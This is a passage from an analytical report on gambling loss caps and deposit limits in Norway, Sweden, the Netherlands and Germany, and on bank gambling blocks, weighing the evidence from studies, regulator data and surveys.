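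Rikstoto customers who chose a loss limit of up to 5,000 kroner a month typically lost 746 kroner in the whole of 2023, and the company's risk-tracking software rated 2% of them as being at moderate or high risk of gambling problems. Those with monthly limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner typically lost 21,167 kroner over the year, and 46% were rated as being at moderate or high risk. Tørdal and colleagues suggest that a compulsory cap of 5,000 kroner a month could be a valuable public health measure.

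The data do not show that a lower cap would make the second group gamble like the first. People who bet heavily need high limits, so a high limit would predict heavy losses even if limits had no effect on anyone. The risk software also uses changes in limits as an input, so part of the link between limits and risk is built in. The study did not record who had reached a limit, but the typical customer in the high-limit group lost less than 1,800 kroner a month, so the limit probably seldom stopped them.

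At least a quarter of the high-limit group, roughly 2,900 people or just under 3% of the customers in the study, lost more than 60,000 kroner in 2023. Nobody could lose that much under a 5,000-kroner cap without replaying winnings. How much the cap would have reduced their total losses depends on where else they would have bet.

### Winnings that raise the limit

One Rikstoto customer had a net loss of 1.65 million kroner in 2023, almost seven times what a limit of 20,000 a month appears to allow. Rikstoto lets customers carry unused parts of their limit forward for up to three months and add winnings from the past 365 days to it. Someone who wins a million kroner in December can therefore lose it all the following year. Replayed winnings are the most likely explanation for the 1.65 million loss, though a technical fault also let 806 customers bet past their limits between December 2022 and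 September 2025. The regulator fined Rikstoto six million kroner for the fault.

Lotteritilsynet reports that 97% of Rikstoto's high-risk customers have switched on the voluntary option to add winnings. The regulator objects that the option lets people keep betting at a very high level for a long time, even if they never pay in new money.

Norsk Tipping compared customers' play in the ten weeks before and after a big win, and found that their weekly losses rose by an average of 43%. Since April 2019 it has barred customers from gambling with prizes above 20,000 kroner, according to its *Fra 8. april kan du ikke spille bort store premier* (2019). The finding suggests that a loss cap needs a rule about winnings to keep a person's gambling steady, though some increase is natural because big winners have more money to lose.

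### A message at 80%

Norsk Tipping also sends customers a message when they have lost 80% of their personal limit. Auer and colleagues studied 4,692 people who received it in early 2017. They matched them with customers of the same age group and sex who played the same games for similar sums but received no message. In 64% of cases, the recipient's expected losses later grew less than those of the matched customers. Chance alone should have produced 50%, so the researchers concluded that the message had an effect.

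That benchmark is probably too low. The study compared each recipient with the average of about 17 matched customers, and a few big spenders can raise that average. Most recipients then fall below it even if the message has no effect. In the exponential distribution, a standard model of lopsided data, 63% of values lie below the average.

A second result avoids this problem. Recipients' expected losses rose by about 10% on average, compared with 55% for the matched customers. But the recipients had nearly reached their limits, while the matched customers had gambled just as much without getting that close. The matched customers must have had higher limits or better luck. The limits alone may therefore explain the difference, and the message may have had no effect.

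Among the tenth of recipients who had lost most, the study found no effect. In the same three months, 38% of that group raised their limit, compared with 15% of the group that had lost least. The main argument for a maximum that people cannot raise is that those closest to serious trouble were the most likely to raise their own limits.

### Did the caps reduce gambling problems?

Norway has made three big changes whose effects can be checked against the surveys. It removed slot machines in 2007, launched the online casino in 2014, and capped losses on nearly all of Norsk Tipping's games in 2016. Norsk Tipping then lowered its casino loss cap more than once.

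The 2007 ban on slot machines had the clearest effect. Engebø and colleagues combined telephone surveys of about 2,000 people a year from 2005 to 2018. The share who had played a gaming machine outside a bingo hall in the past year averaged 18.7% before the ban and 1.5% in the six years after it. Gambling of any kind fell from 82% to 76%. Some people moved to other games, as gambling rose from 3.6% to 4.2% on foreign websites and from 1.7% to 2.3% in bingo halls, but these increases were much smaller than the fall in machine gambling. An earlier study of 1,293 slot machine players, surveyed before and after the ban, also found fewer gambling problems afterwards.

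A loss cap cannot have caused any of this, because the first capped machines arrived two years later. The reform shows the effect of taking away a popular form of gambling. Multix adds one piece of evidence about caps, since machine play stayed at about 1.6% even after the terminals had been in place for years. But Norway had also cut the number of machines by four-fifths and required a card, and either change could have kept people away without a cap.

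The 2014 launch tested whether players would choose a capped product over an uncapped one. Gambling on foreign websites barely changed, averaging 4.2% before the launch and 4.5% after, while such sites were advertising more. Meanwhile, the share of Norwegians who played online casino, bingo or scratch games rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. The state's casino may have held foreign companies back, as Engebø and colleagues conclude, but it also seems to have introduced many people to casino games. KongKasino has kept growing and had 400,000 players in 2025, twice as many as five or six years earlier. A cap limits each player's losses, but a state that uses it to justify offering a riskier product can end up with more players.

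The cap on all games is the hardest change to assess because the surveys of gambling problems are years apart. A survey published in 2016, before the cap took effect, classed 0.9% of respondents as problem gamblers. The figure was about 1.3% in 2019, based on numbers from Engebø and colleagues, and 0.6% in 2022, according to Tørdal and colleagues. A proposal before Norway's parliament gives the 2022 estimate as about 23,000 people.

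Gambling problems rose in the three years after Norway introduced the 20,000-kroner ceiling. They might have risen more without it, but there is no sign in the surveys that the ceiling reduced them. Problems fell later, which fits the timing of the much lower casino caps of December 2020 and September 2021. The fall also fits the account data, in which low caps stopped many players but the overall ceiling stopped few.

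Other explanations also fit the timing. The pandemic disrupted both gambling and people's finances. Norsk Tipping introduced longer compulsory breaks at the same time as the first casino cut. Norway also restricted advertising for foreign gambling companies and told banks to block payments to them. The regulator thinks the payment ban has done more than any other measure to move players to the legal companies. (Norway only began blocking foreign websites in 2025, so that can't have contributed.) With one survey before these changes and one after, no statistical method can separate their effects.

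The surveys also have weaknesses. In 2019 the University of Bergen invited 30,000 people aged 16 to 74, and about a third responded, down from 44% in 2013. The national estimate of 55,000 problem gamblers is based on about 120 respondents. People in serious financial trouble may also be less likely to fill in a questionnaire. The government's *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029* nevertheless describes the fall in problem gambling as statistically significant, and a drop of more than half is too large to dismiss as chance.

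According to the same plan, Norsk Tipping's own later figures show some increase in problems, especially among young men. In a 2025 University of Bergen survey of 9,000 children aged 12 to 17, 7.1% met the criteria for gambling problems, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Video games*. That result is not evidence against the caps, because Norsk Tipping accepts nobody under 18.

The age limits of 2025 would allow a much better test. The most a player can lose in a month rises from 5,000 kroner at age 24 to 20,000 at 25. People a few months either side of their 25th birthday should be alike in nearly every other way, and payment bans, advertising rules and economic conditions affect them equally. Researchers could compare the two groups' total gambling, using bank records to include foreign sites. A jump at 25 would be good evidence of how much gambling the lower cap had prevented. Lotteritilsynet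 attributes a recent fall in average casino losses partly to the limits for young players, but also to warning messages and other measures.

### Play elsewhere after the limit

Soon after the all-games cap began, Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers about it. According to the summary in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022), four-fifths were positive about the cap, and very few said they gambled with other companies after reaching a limit. Tørdal and colleagues add that this was true even of high-risk gamblers, although about a third of that group viewed the cap less favourably.

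This is the most direct evidence that Norwegian limits reduce gambling instead of moving it, but it has two weaknesses. The survey reached people who were still Norsk Tipping customers, so it would have missed anyone who had left for a foreign site because of the cap. It also relied on gamblers' own reports, which are unreliable on the subject of limits. When Auer and Griffiths checked a similar survey in Germany against account records, 60.5% of players said they had reached the maximum deposit, but only 7.6% had.

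Calls to Norway's gambling helpline suggest that the people in most trouble play both at Norsk Tipping and with foreign companies. In 2025 the helpline had 422 first-time conversations in which online casino games were the main or only problem. Of these, 273 concerned only foreign companies, 110 concerned both Norsk Tipping and a foreign company, and 15 concerned Norsk Tipping alone. So almost nine in ten conversations about Norsk Tipping's casino also concerned a foreign one.

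Norsk Tipping estimates that it has 65% of the online casino market by revenue, yet hardly anyone calls the helpline about its casino alone. Its caps may be keeping most customers from serious harm. Heavy gamblers may also reach the caps and move to uncapped foreign sites, where they have their worst losses. The helpline figures fit both explanations, and both may be true. First-time calls about gambling rose by 44% in 2025, almost entirely because of online casinos.

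Lotteritilsynet estimates that foreign companies take about 31% of the money in sports betting, casino games and horse racing, and about 13% of the whole market. These estimates may be too low. One of the regulator's methods multiplies visits to foreign sites by Norsk Tipping's average revenue per visit, but people presumably lose more per visit on sites without mandatory loss limits.

In the formula for a player's maximum loss, *kB* + *U*, the state has therefore fixed the limit, *B*, and kept the number of accounts, *k*, small. A player can still have more than one legal account, each with its own limit, and could lose 20,000 kroner a month with Norsk Tipping, another 20,000 with Norsk Rikstoto and 4,400 in bingo halls. But nobody can open many accounts the way British or Australian gamblers can, because Norsk Tipping checks every customer's identity electronically. The uncounted amount,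 *U*, is what the player loses abroad, and Norway can only make that money harder to send.

### A seller that mostly cooperates

A state monopoly makes a cap easier to enforce because one company keeps the records for most legal gambling. It also changes the company's motives. Few private companies would choose to stop their customers from gambling away a jackpot, but the state owns Norsk Tipping outright, all its surplus goes to good causes, and parliament has told it that its main task is to prevent gambling problems. It can cut its customers' losses by hundreds of millions of kroner a year without a shareholder objecting, and in 2020 and 2021 it set out to do so.

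The company still has an interest in revenue, however. It must be attractive enough to keep players away from foreign casinos, which gives it a legitimate reason to want more customers. KongKasino gained almost 50,000 customers in 2025, and Lotteritilsynet doubts that the company's measures to restrain play there are strong enough. Charities and clubs that depend on gambling income also have an interest in revenue. According to the proposal in Stortinget, the new bingo hall limits will have dramatic consequences for voluntary organizations.

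Even a seller that is willing to protect its customers can fail to do so. For four months in 2024, a fault prevented people using Norsk Tipping's iPhone and iPad app from excluding themselves from gambling, and the regulator fined the company 36 million kroner. Regulators also had to tell the company that its pause and exclusion buttons were too hard to find. After it made them more visible in November 2025, exclusions from KongKasino rose by 350%. A seller trying to protect its revenue could have left the buttons hard to find and attributed their low use to a lack of demand.

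Foreign casinos also seek profit from Norwegian gamblers, but they operate outside the cap. Krüger and Rangnes (2026), in *Slik lokker spillselskapene problemspillerne tilbake*, collected accounts from more than 100 people with gambling problems, who describe massive pressure from gambling companies that contact them. Norway's experience is therefore useful evidence of how a cap works with the company's help, but there is very little evidence from Norway of what would happen if the company tried to get round it. A firm whose software learns from revenue would be closer to the foreign casinos than to Norsk Tipping.

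In September 2026 the government proposed bringing online poker players under a loss cap by letting Norsk Tipping offer the game, which the company says 100,000 to 130,000 Norwegians already play on foreign sites (Lexander and Kessel, 2026, *Regjeringen foreslår lovendring for å la Norsk Tipping drive lovlig nettpoker*). Spillavhengighet Norge, an organization for people with gambling problems, sees some merit in the plan but fears that poker players will be tempted by the other games on the same site. The proposed cap is 5,000 kroner a day (Tupikova, 2026, *Norway Proposes Letting Norsk Tipping Offer Online Poker*). If the overall ceiling also applies, a player who lost that much every day would reach it in four days.

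## One limit per company or one limit for all

Norway can cap what a person loses because one company sells most of the country's gambling. Most European countries license many competing companies instead, so their regulators have to decide whether a limit applies to what a customer pays in to each company separately or to the customer's total across all of them.

Sweden and the Netherlands set limits per company, while Germany set one for its whole licensed online market.

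| | Sweden | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | July 2020 to November 2021 | Since October 2024 | Since July 2021 |
| Limit | 5,000 kronor a week | €700 a month, or €300 under age 24 | €1,000 a month |
| What counts | Deposits | Deposits minus withdrawals | Deposits |
| One total for all companies | No | No | Yes |
| Legal way to deposit more | Another account | Another account, or proof of means | Proof of means |

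### Sweden's cap at each casino

Sweden adopted its cap as a temporary measure, out of concern that the pandemic would cause more gambling problems. The cap covered online casino games and the state's gaming machines, but not sports betting. A player could deposit up to 5,000 kronor (then about $560) a week with each company, so someone with accounts at four online casinos could deposit 20,000 kronor a week without any casino breaking the rule.

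*Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, 2022) reports a survey in which Svenska Spel, the state-owned gambling company, asked customers who had reached the cap what they did next. The company identified 4,782 customers who had deposited at least 5,000 kronor in a single week between July and early October 2020 and had lost at least 1,000 of it on casino games, bingo or poker. It could contact 3,442 of them, and stopped collecting answers after the first 619. More than half of those 619 had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems.

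Only 372 knew that the government's cap had applied to them, although Svenska Spel had sent all of them an automatic notice. The questions about later gambling went only to those 372.

| Reported after the cap | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|
| Total gambling fell | 39% |
| Total gambling stayed about the same | 47% |
| Total gambling rose | 8% |
| Played more online casino with other companies | 33% |
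| Reached the cap at another company as well | 41% |
| Played casino, poker or bingo with more than one company | 83% |

The last figure overstates the leakage to other casinos. The question covered everything since the start of July, so the figure includes people who had always used several casinos and carried on as before. A better measure is the share who said they played more online casino elsewhere after Svenska Spel stopped them, which was a third overall. That share was 42% among people with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems and 19% among the others.

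Even so, about five times as many people said their total gambling had fallen as said it had risen. People with gambling problems were about as likely as the others to report a fall but more likely to report a rise (11% compared with 2%), though those percentages represent only 24 people and two people.

The survey relied on gamblers' own accounts of a summer when the pandemic was also changing their habits, and it had no comparison group without a cap. Svenska Spel also had a stake in the answers, because its capped customers were taking their money to competitors. It employed two of the study's three authors and sponsored Håkansson's university post. But the survey found that two in five of these customers had reached the same cap at another company, which a single company's account records could not show.

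### The Dutch deposit threshold

Under the Dutch rules of October 2024, a customer who wants a gross deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24, must contact the company. Under the same rules, the gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, expects the company to block further deposits once net deposits pass €700 in a calendar month, or €300 for those under 24, whatever limit the customer has chosen. The company can lift the block if it has reason to believe that the customer can afford the losses.

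The Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* compares the months before and after the change, using records that licensed companies must store in a central database.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts over the net deposit threshold | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
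| Share of revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Monthly growth in active accounts | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Accounts per player | about 2.5 | about 2.4 |
| Monthly Google searches for illegal sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

According to the regulator, losses per account fell by 31%. The threshold clearly stopped most people from losing very large sums through a single account within the first month. The further drop to 2.2% may reflect the regulator's warning to companies in February 2025 to check customers' means more carefully. By May, the licensed market's monthly revenue was 16% lower than in September 2024.

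Combining the averages with the revenue shares gives a rough estimate of how losses shifted. For every 100 accounts, the heaviest losers together lost about €8,600 a month before the rules and €1,700 afterwards. The combined net losses of all the other accounts rose from about €3,000 to €6,400 a month, which offset about half of the drop among the heaviest losers.

Part of that increase is harmless. A customer who used to lose €2,000 and now stops at €700 has moved into the lower group while losing much less. About three accounts in every hundred left the top group, and if each now loses €700, they explain €2,100 of the €3,400 increase. The rest could come from many sources, including the same customers' accounts at other companies.

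### Losses per account and losses per person

Suppose a gambler loses €1,400 a month with one company. The company starts blocking deposits above €700 a month, so the gambler opens an account with a second company and loses €700 there too. In the regulator's data, the average loss per account has halved and one fewer account loses more than €1,000, but the gambler still loses €1,400 a month.

The Dutch database cannot show whether players switch companies, because it holds pseudonymous records that nobody can link across companies. The regulator instead looked at the average number of accounts per player, which stayed at about 2.4 and seemed to rule out much switching. But an average can hide switching by a small group. If 3% of players each opened two extra accounts, it would rise only from 2.40 to 2.46, and those 3% could easily include most of the people the threshold was meant to protect.

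The number of active accounts was already growing faster. Growth of 1.1% a month adds up to 14% in a year, and 2.3% a month to 31%. Customers also used more of their accounts rarely (on fewer than six days a month) and fewer of them often (on 16 days or more). This could be because people gambled less or because they spread the same gambling over several sites.

Later figures are stronger evidence of spreading. According to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), the average loss per account fell from €77 a month in the first half of 2025 to €73 in the second, while the average loss per player rose from €117 to €124. The number of accounts used each month grew from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, but the estimated number of players did not grow. The regulator now thinks some players may be using extra accounts to get around the limits.

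The rise to €124 is weak evidence by itself. Revenue was almost the same in both halves of the year, so the whole increase comes from a fall in the estimated number of players, from 850,000 to 810,000. That estimate relies on a panel of about 6,000 people whose phones and computers run tracking software. About 300 of them gamble online, so the 5% fall amounts to roughly 15 people.

In the first half of 2024, before the rules, the average player lost €160 a month. By late 2025, the loss per player had fallen by less than a quarter from that level, while the loss per account was 37% lower than in the months before the rules. The limits probably did reduce what people lost with licensed companies, but by considerably less than the fall in losses per account.

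In late 2025, 60% of players used a single licensed company, a share that had grown slightly. Yet the average was 3.2 companies per player, up from 2.8 a year earlier, because 21% used four or more. To produce that average, the people in this group must have used about ten companies each. With ten accounts, a player could make net deposits of €7,000 a month before anyone asked about income. The panel contains only about 60 such people, and few of them can be depositing the maximum at every company, but a limit per company is weakest for this group.

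A per-company limit also changes which companies earn the money. The market share of the three largest Dutch operators fell from 45–55% in December 2024 to 30–40% a year later. It had been falling since the market opened in 2021, so the limits are not the only cause. Still, small companies can cheaply recruit customers whom large ones turn away.

In the first half of 2026, accounts again rose while the number of players held steady (Tupikova, 2026, *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*).

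Smaller losses have not clearly led to fewer gambling problems. The research company Ipsos surveyed 7,608 people in spring 2025, about half a year after the rules began. It classed 9% of online gamblers as high-risk, the same share as in 2024, while the moderate-risk group grew from 9% to 11%. Debts and habits from before October 2024 may explain some of this, and a later survey would be a fairer test.

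### A tax rise three months later

The Dutch government raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% of revenue in January 2025, and to 37.8% a year later. A company can recover some of the cost by paying smaller prizes or cutting its advertising, and either could change how much people lose and where they play. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written jointly with the finance ministry, concludes that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the tax and the limits.

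Online revenue fell sharply in October 2024, when the limits began, and then stayed fairly stable through the first tax rise in January 2025. This timing makes the limits the more likely cause of the fall in players' losses at licensed companies. The tax is harder to rule out as a reason players moved to illegal sites, although the licensed companies' share was already declining before the tax rose.

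Two smaller changes make the comparison even harder to interpret. The European football championship in the summer of 2024 raised betting in the months before the limits. Sponsorship of television programmes and events by online gambling companies also ended that July, which made the licensed sites less visible.

The limits also cost the state money. It had expected the first tax rise to bring in an extra €108 million in 2025 but received about €2 million, partly because the player protection rules had shrunk the revenue it was taxing. A finance ministry can therefore have the same interest in weak limits that Nova Scotia's government had as the owner of its gaming machines.

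### Germany's shared total

Germany's State Treaty on Gambling, which took effect in July 2021, requires online gamblers to set a monthly deposit limit that applies across all licensed companies. The limit normally can't exceed €1,000. The German states' joint gambling regulator runs a central system, LUGAS, that tracks each gambler's total deposits.

Before a company accepts a deposit, it sends the amount to a file that holds the player's limit and the total deposited so far that month. If the new deposit fits within the limit, the file adds it to the total and the company takes the money. Otherwise, the company must refuse it. A player with a €1,000 limit who has already deposited €600 with a bookmaker can deposit €400 at an online casino, but not €500.

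The casino needs only a yes or a no, so it doesn't have to learn where the other €600 went. But the state ends up with a record of how much every online gambler deposits, and some people will object to that.

In the formula for a player's maximum loss, *kB* + *U*, the shared file reduces *k*, the number of separately counted accounts, to one. Opening a fifth account therefore does not increase the amount a German gambler can lose. This works only if the file links each person's accounts across all companies, which Nova Scotia's cards could not ensure.

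LUGAS counts deposits, so players can still bet winnings that stay in their accounts. It also does not count cash put into machines in arcades or money sent to unlicensed websites.

The Netherlands already has some of what it would need for a shared limit. Every time someone tries to log in to a licensed gambling site, the company must check a national register of people who are barred from gambling, most of them at their own request. About 111,500 people were on it in January 2026. Sweden has a similar register. Both countries can recognise the same person at every licensed company, but their registers show only whether that person may play. A shared limit would also require adding up the person's deposits across companies.

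### Who may exceed the limit

Germany and the Netherlands let customers exceed the limit if they can afford to. In Germany, a customer who shows sufficient means can have a limit of up to €10,000 a month. Companies may let a small fraction of their customers go as high as €30,000.

These exemptions can undo much of the shared file's benefit. Raising one person's limit from €1,000 to €10,000 raises their maximum loss as much as giving them ten accounts with separate €1,000 limits. How well the German system protects people with large losses therefore depends on what counts as proof.

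The main dispute is over credit checks. German betting companies have relied on Schufa, the country's largest credit bureau, to decide whether a customer qualifies for a higher limit. The check takes seconds and doesn't require payslips or bank statements. Supporters argue that a more intrusive check would lead many customers to leave licensed sites for unlicensed ones with no checks.

The objection is that a credit bureau estimates how likely a person is to repay debts, largely from whether they have done so in the past, not how much they can afford to lose. Someone who earns €2,000 a month and has always paid their bills may have an excellent record, yet could not lose €10,000 a month for long. A gambler who is running through savings or borrowing from relatives may also look creditworthy until the money is gone. A credit check can identify people who are already in trouble, but a limit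 is supposed to take effect before that.

Dutch companies have used various methods to check what customers can afford, and the regulator's warning in February 2025 suggests that not all of these methods were strict. In both countries, the company that judges what a customer can afford also profits from that customer's losses. A bank or tax office would not have this conflict of interest, but it would have to know that the person gambles.

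Exemptions matter because of the money they involve. In late 2025, only 0.6% of Dutch accounts lost more than €1,000 in a month, but they supplied 15% of the revenue. Some of those customers were probably replaying old winnings, and others had presumably passed an affordability check.

Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the Dutch regulator, wrote that an affordability check may encourage customers to open another legal account or switch to illegal sites, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*. In the Netherlands, the easiest way to avoid the check is to use another licensed company, while a German gambler who refuses it has to leave the licensed market.

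The treaty requires the German states to report on its effects by the end of 2026. For the deposit limit, the most useful data would be how many people have exemptions, what evidence each exemption relied on, and how much those people later lost.

### Measuring gambling that nobody reports

Arguments about limits usually depend on the channelling rate, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators. Licensed companies report their revenue, but researchers have to estimate the size of unlicensed ones from traces their customers leave.

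Few people in a general survey gamble on unlicensed sites, some who do will not admit it, and others do not know which sites have a licence. Tracking software does not depend on honesty or memory, because it records the sites people visit, but a tracked panel is expensive and therefore small. The Dutch panel suggests that in late 2025 about 480,000 people a month gambled only with licensed companies, 20,000 with both kinds and 30,000 only with unlicensed ones. The channelling rate is 95% if the people who use both count as channelled and 91% if they do not. The estimates for unlicensed gambling are based on about 30 panel members at most.

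The licensed share is very different when measured by revenue. The Dutch regulator estimates unlicensed revenue from how often people in the Netherlands search for each site on Google. After corrections, it put the licensed share at 53% for the same six months.

If both estimates are right, the 50,000 people who use unlicensed sites lose an average of almost €1,800 a month there, compared with about €200 for people who gamble with licensed companies. The regulator thinks players on illegal sites do lose considerably more. A ninefold difference is possible, since those sites have no deposit limits and may attract the heaviest gamblers. But the difference could also arise because the panel misses many of their customers or because the search method overestimates their revenue.

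Searches and web visits are easy to count, but estimating revenue from them requires an assumption about how much each visit brings in. Suppose licensed sites receive a million visits and earn €10 million, while unlicensed sites receive 600,000 visits. If an unlicensed visit brings in half as much as a licensed one, the channelling rate is 77%. If it brings in 1.6 times as much, the rate is 51%. Nobody outside the unlicensed companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

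Those two results resemble the dispute in Germany. The regulator's side relies on a channelling rate of 77%, while a 2023 study by the Leipzig economist Gunther Schnabl for two industry associations put the rate at about half. The example shows only how easily estimates can diverge, and the German ones may differ for other reasons. Researchers have to decide which foreign sites are aimed at Germans and whether one rate should cover both sports betting and online slots. Each side also has a preferred answer, because a high rate suggests that the regulator is doing its job and a low one supports the companies' case for looser rules.

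Unlicensed companies may even interfere with the measurement. In 2024 and 2025, the illegal market appeared to quadruple in the Dutch search data within a few months and then halve. The regulator traced the swings to three sites and suspected that someone was inflating their search numbers. When it removed those sites from the data, the sudden growth disappeared. The 23% rise in searches after the limits began comes from a report that predates this correction, so some of that rise may be artificial too.

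The regulator has repeatedly revised its money estimates. The earliest series in the table comes from its annual report (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026), and the second comes from its spring monitoring report. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports the latest.

| Published | Earlier period | Later period | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2025 | 51% (end of 2024) | 49% (early 2025) | Down |
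| Spring 2026 | 56% (early 2025) | 53% (late 2025) | Down |
| October 2026 | 54% (2024) | 59% (2025) | Up |

The estimate for early 2025 alone moved from 49% to 56%, and the most recent series reverses the trend. A country should not keep or drop its deposit limit because of a change of two or three points in one of these series.

### Do caps send players offshore?

People who think caps push players to unlicensed sites can point to the heaviest gamblers, who are the only ones to reach the limit and so have a reason to leave. Their departure would barely change the number of licensed players, but it could move a lot of money, since fewer than 4% of Dutch accounts supplied three-quarters of licensed revenue before the rules. These gamblers are also the most likely to have gambling problems, and unlicensed sites usually have no limits, checks on what players can afford, or exclusion register.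 Such sites are easy to find now that chatbots will name some.

Licensed Dutch online revenue fell from €697 million in the second half of 2024 to €600 million in the first half of 2025, according to the Kansspelautoriteit. It then stayed flat, while licensed online gambling in the European Union grew by 11% in 2025. Some of the lost revenue may have gone abroad, and Groothuizen accepts that the regulator's own measures could be one reason the illegal market has grown.

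But the channelling rate can fall without anyone moving to an unlicensed company. Suppose players lose €100 million a month to licensed companies and €50 million to unlicensed ones, for a channelling rate of 67%. A cap then reduces licensed losses by €20 million, and no player switches. The rate falls to 62% even though the cap worked as intended, because the licensed market has shrunk and the unlicensed one has stayed the same.

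If half of the €20 million moved, the rate would drop to 57%, but players' total losses would be €10 million lower. Total losses rise only when the extra money lost offshore exceeds the money the cap saved. That can happen to an individual who moves to a site without limits and loses more there than before. For the population, the important figure is total losses across both markets, especially among people who reached the cap.

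Other causes may explain why people use unlicensed sites. Groothuizen mentions cryptocurrency gambling, AI and a growing illegal market worldwide. Germany introduced its deposit limit together with a maximum stake of €1 a spin on online slots and a tax of about 5% on every stake. A German company with the 4.2% margin of British online casinos could not cover the tax. German companies therefore have to pay out less in winnings, which gives players a reason to go elsewhere long before they reach a deposit limit.

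Someone who reaches a Dutch limit and then carries on elsewhere would appear in the panel as a customer of both licensed and unlicensed companies. The recent growth in unlicensed play, however, has been mostly among people who use only unlicensed companies. Some may have switched completely to avoid the checks, while others may be on the exclusion register and unable to play legally at all. Because the panel is so small, this is only a weak reason to doubt that players are turning to unlicensed sites after reaching their limits.

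The latest Dutch estimate supports the limits. If the licensed share of revenue rose from 54% to 59% while licensed revenue fell, unlicensed revenue must have fallen by at least 18%, which would mean the illegal market shrank in the first full year of the limits. The October figures also show licensed revenue rising by about 11% in the first half of 2026, to roughly €670 million, though the regulator links part of that to the men's football World Cup. Because the method has changed so often, the estimate casts doubt on confident claims of an exodus but doesn't prove that none took place.

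The evidence for movement between licensed companies is stronger. Capped Swedish gamblers reported it, and the number of Dutch accounts is growing faster than the number of players. A shared limit would stop this movement, and Groothuizen says many Dutch politicians want one. He expects that some players would then leave for illegal sites, perhaps fewer than people fear, and that the number would depend on how high the limit is. He also argues that licensed companies need some advertising to stay visible and compete, but the government plans to ban it for online gambling.

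Choosing the amount is difficult because a shared limit of €700 would be far stricter than the present one for anybody with several accounts. A gambler who now deposits €700 a month with each of three companies would have to give up €1,400 of deposits or take that money to an unlicensed site. A shared limit of €2,100 would neither give this person a reason to leave nor add to their protection. It would still cut deposits by €4,900 a month for someone who deposits €700 with each of ten companies.

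## Limits held by a bank, a device or a payment agent

Operators or public bodies track the totals for nearly all the limits described so far. A bank can do this instead, and it sees card payments to every gambling company a customer uses. A €700 monthly limit at a Dutch gambler's bank would therefore cover all the companies together. A bank also stands to gain much less from a customer's losses than an operator does.

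### How a bank blocks gambling payments

When someone pays by card, the payment request includes a merchant category code, a number that identifies the kind of business. The code for gambling is 7995. If the customer has switched on a gambling block, the bank declines any card payment with that code.

Monzo, a British app-based bank, introduced the first such block in 2018. Monzo's *Managing your gambling spend* explains that customers turn the block on in the app and choose how long they must wait to turn it off, from two days to a year. They can change the waiting period only after it has passed in full. Customers who have talked to Monzo staff about their gambling must also message staff before the block comes off.

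Sources conflict on how long a wait people choose. According to GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone*, the average wait rose from three months to ten after Monzo extended the maximum to a year. But Focus Gaming News' *Monzo sees rise in use of gambling block function in the UK* reports that 75% of customers choose 48 hours. The two figures can't describe the same people, because if three-quarters wait two days, the average can't be much above three months even if everyone else picks a full year.

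A few banks also offer a spending limit, usually over a rolling 30 days. A rolling limit of £200 stops a customer from spending £200 on 31 March and another £200 on 1 April, which a calendar-month limit would allow.

Limits may attract people who find a block too drastic. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023) suggests that offering both tools leads more people to use one, particularly people at lower risk. But the organisation's experiments also gave some evidence that people at higher risk may choose a limit when they would otherwise have chosen a block.

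### Many blocks, little evidence

Monzo says that more than 700,000 of its customers have used its gambling block, and it said earlier that under 10% switch it off. The block stopped £9 million in payments in 2024, which is only about £13 for each person who has ever used it, so most of them can't have triggered it often. Some had presumably stopped gambling, while others may have been paying from another bank. The total also counts repeated attempts, so a customer who tries to pay £50 four times adds £200 to it.

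In two surveys reported in *Voluntary Self-Exclusion and Contingency Management*, one of them of students, participants were asked about help for someone with a gambling problem. They were more willing to recommend a bank block than Gamstop, the national self-exclusion scheme, or Gamban, which blocks gambling websites. But the surveys measured opinions about what would work, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling support via financial services firms* (2024) described evidence on the tools' effectiveness as scarce.

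The organisation then ran a randomized trial with 9,701 UK customers of Danske Bank whose gambling had recently cost them more than £150 in four weeks (Behavioural Insights Team, *Financial institutions as harm reducers*, 2026). In November 2024 the bank sent two-thirds of them one of two messages in its app. One offered free tools for managing gambling spending. The other asked customers how much they thought they spent on gambling each month and added that most people underestimate it.

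About 64% of recipients opened the message, but fewer than 3% followed the link for more information. Across the trial, including the customers who received no message, 57 people (0.6%) set up a new block or limit. The researchers attribute the low uptake mainly to the set-up process, which customers could not complete in the app.

Over the next 11 weeks, gambling deposits were 1.2% lower among customers offered free tools and 3.0% lower among those asked about their spending, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers find it somewhat encouraging that several measures moved in the hoped-for direction, but the tools can hardly be the reason. The better of the two messages led to only two or three extra tools per thousand customers. Even if each extra tool had made an average gambler stop completely, deposits would have fallen by only about 0.3%. The question about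 spending barely changed the use of tools, so if the 3.0% difference is real, the question itself must have made people cut down.

The trial therefore tests the messages fairly but provides almost no evidence about the blocks. To test the blocks, a bank could randomly vary the default waiting period or offer in-app set-up to half of its customers, then pool its records with other banks to see whether customers moved their spending to those banks.

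### Payments that a block misses

Danske's tools do not stop bank transfers, cash withdrawals, e-wallet top-ups, lottery tickets from some shops or purchases inside video games. A customer can also pay from an account at another bank. The gap for in-game purchases matters beyond gambling, because a game or companion app can be just as effective at getting people to spend without carrying the gambling code.

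Monzo has extended its gambling block to some payments that customers make straight from their bank accounts, without a card. Finextra's *Monzo extends gambling block to payments made via open banking* describes a deal under which the payment company TrueLayer flags these payments.

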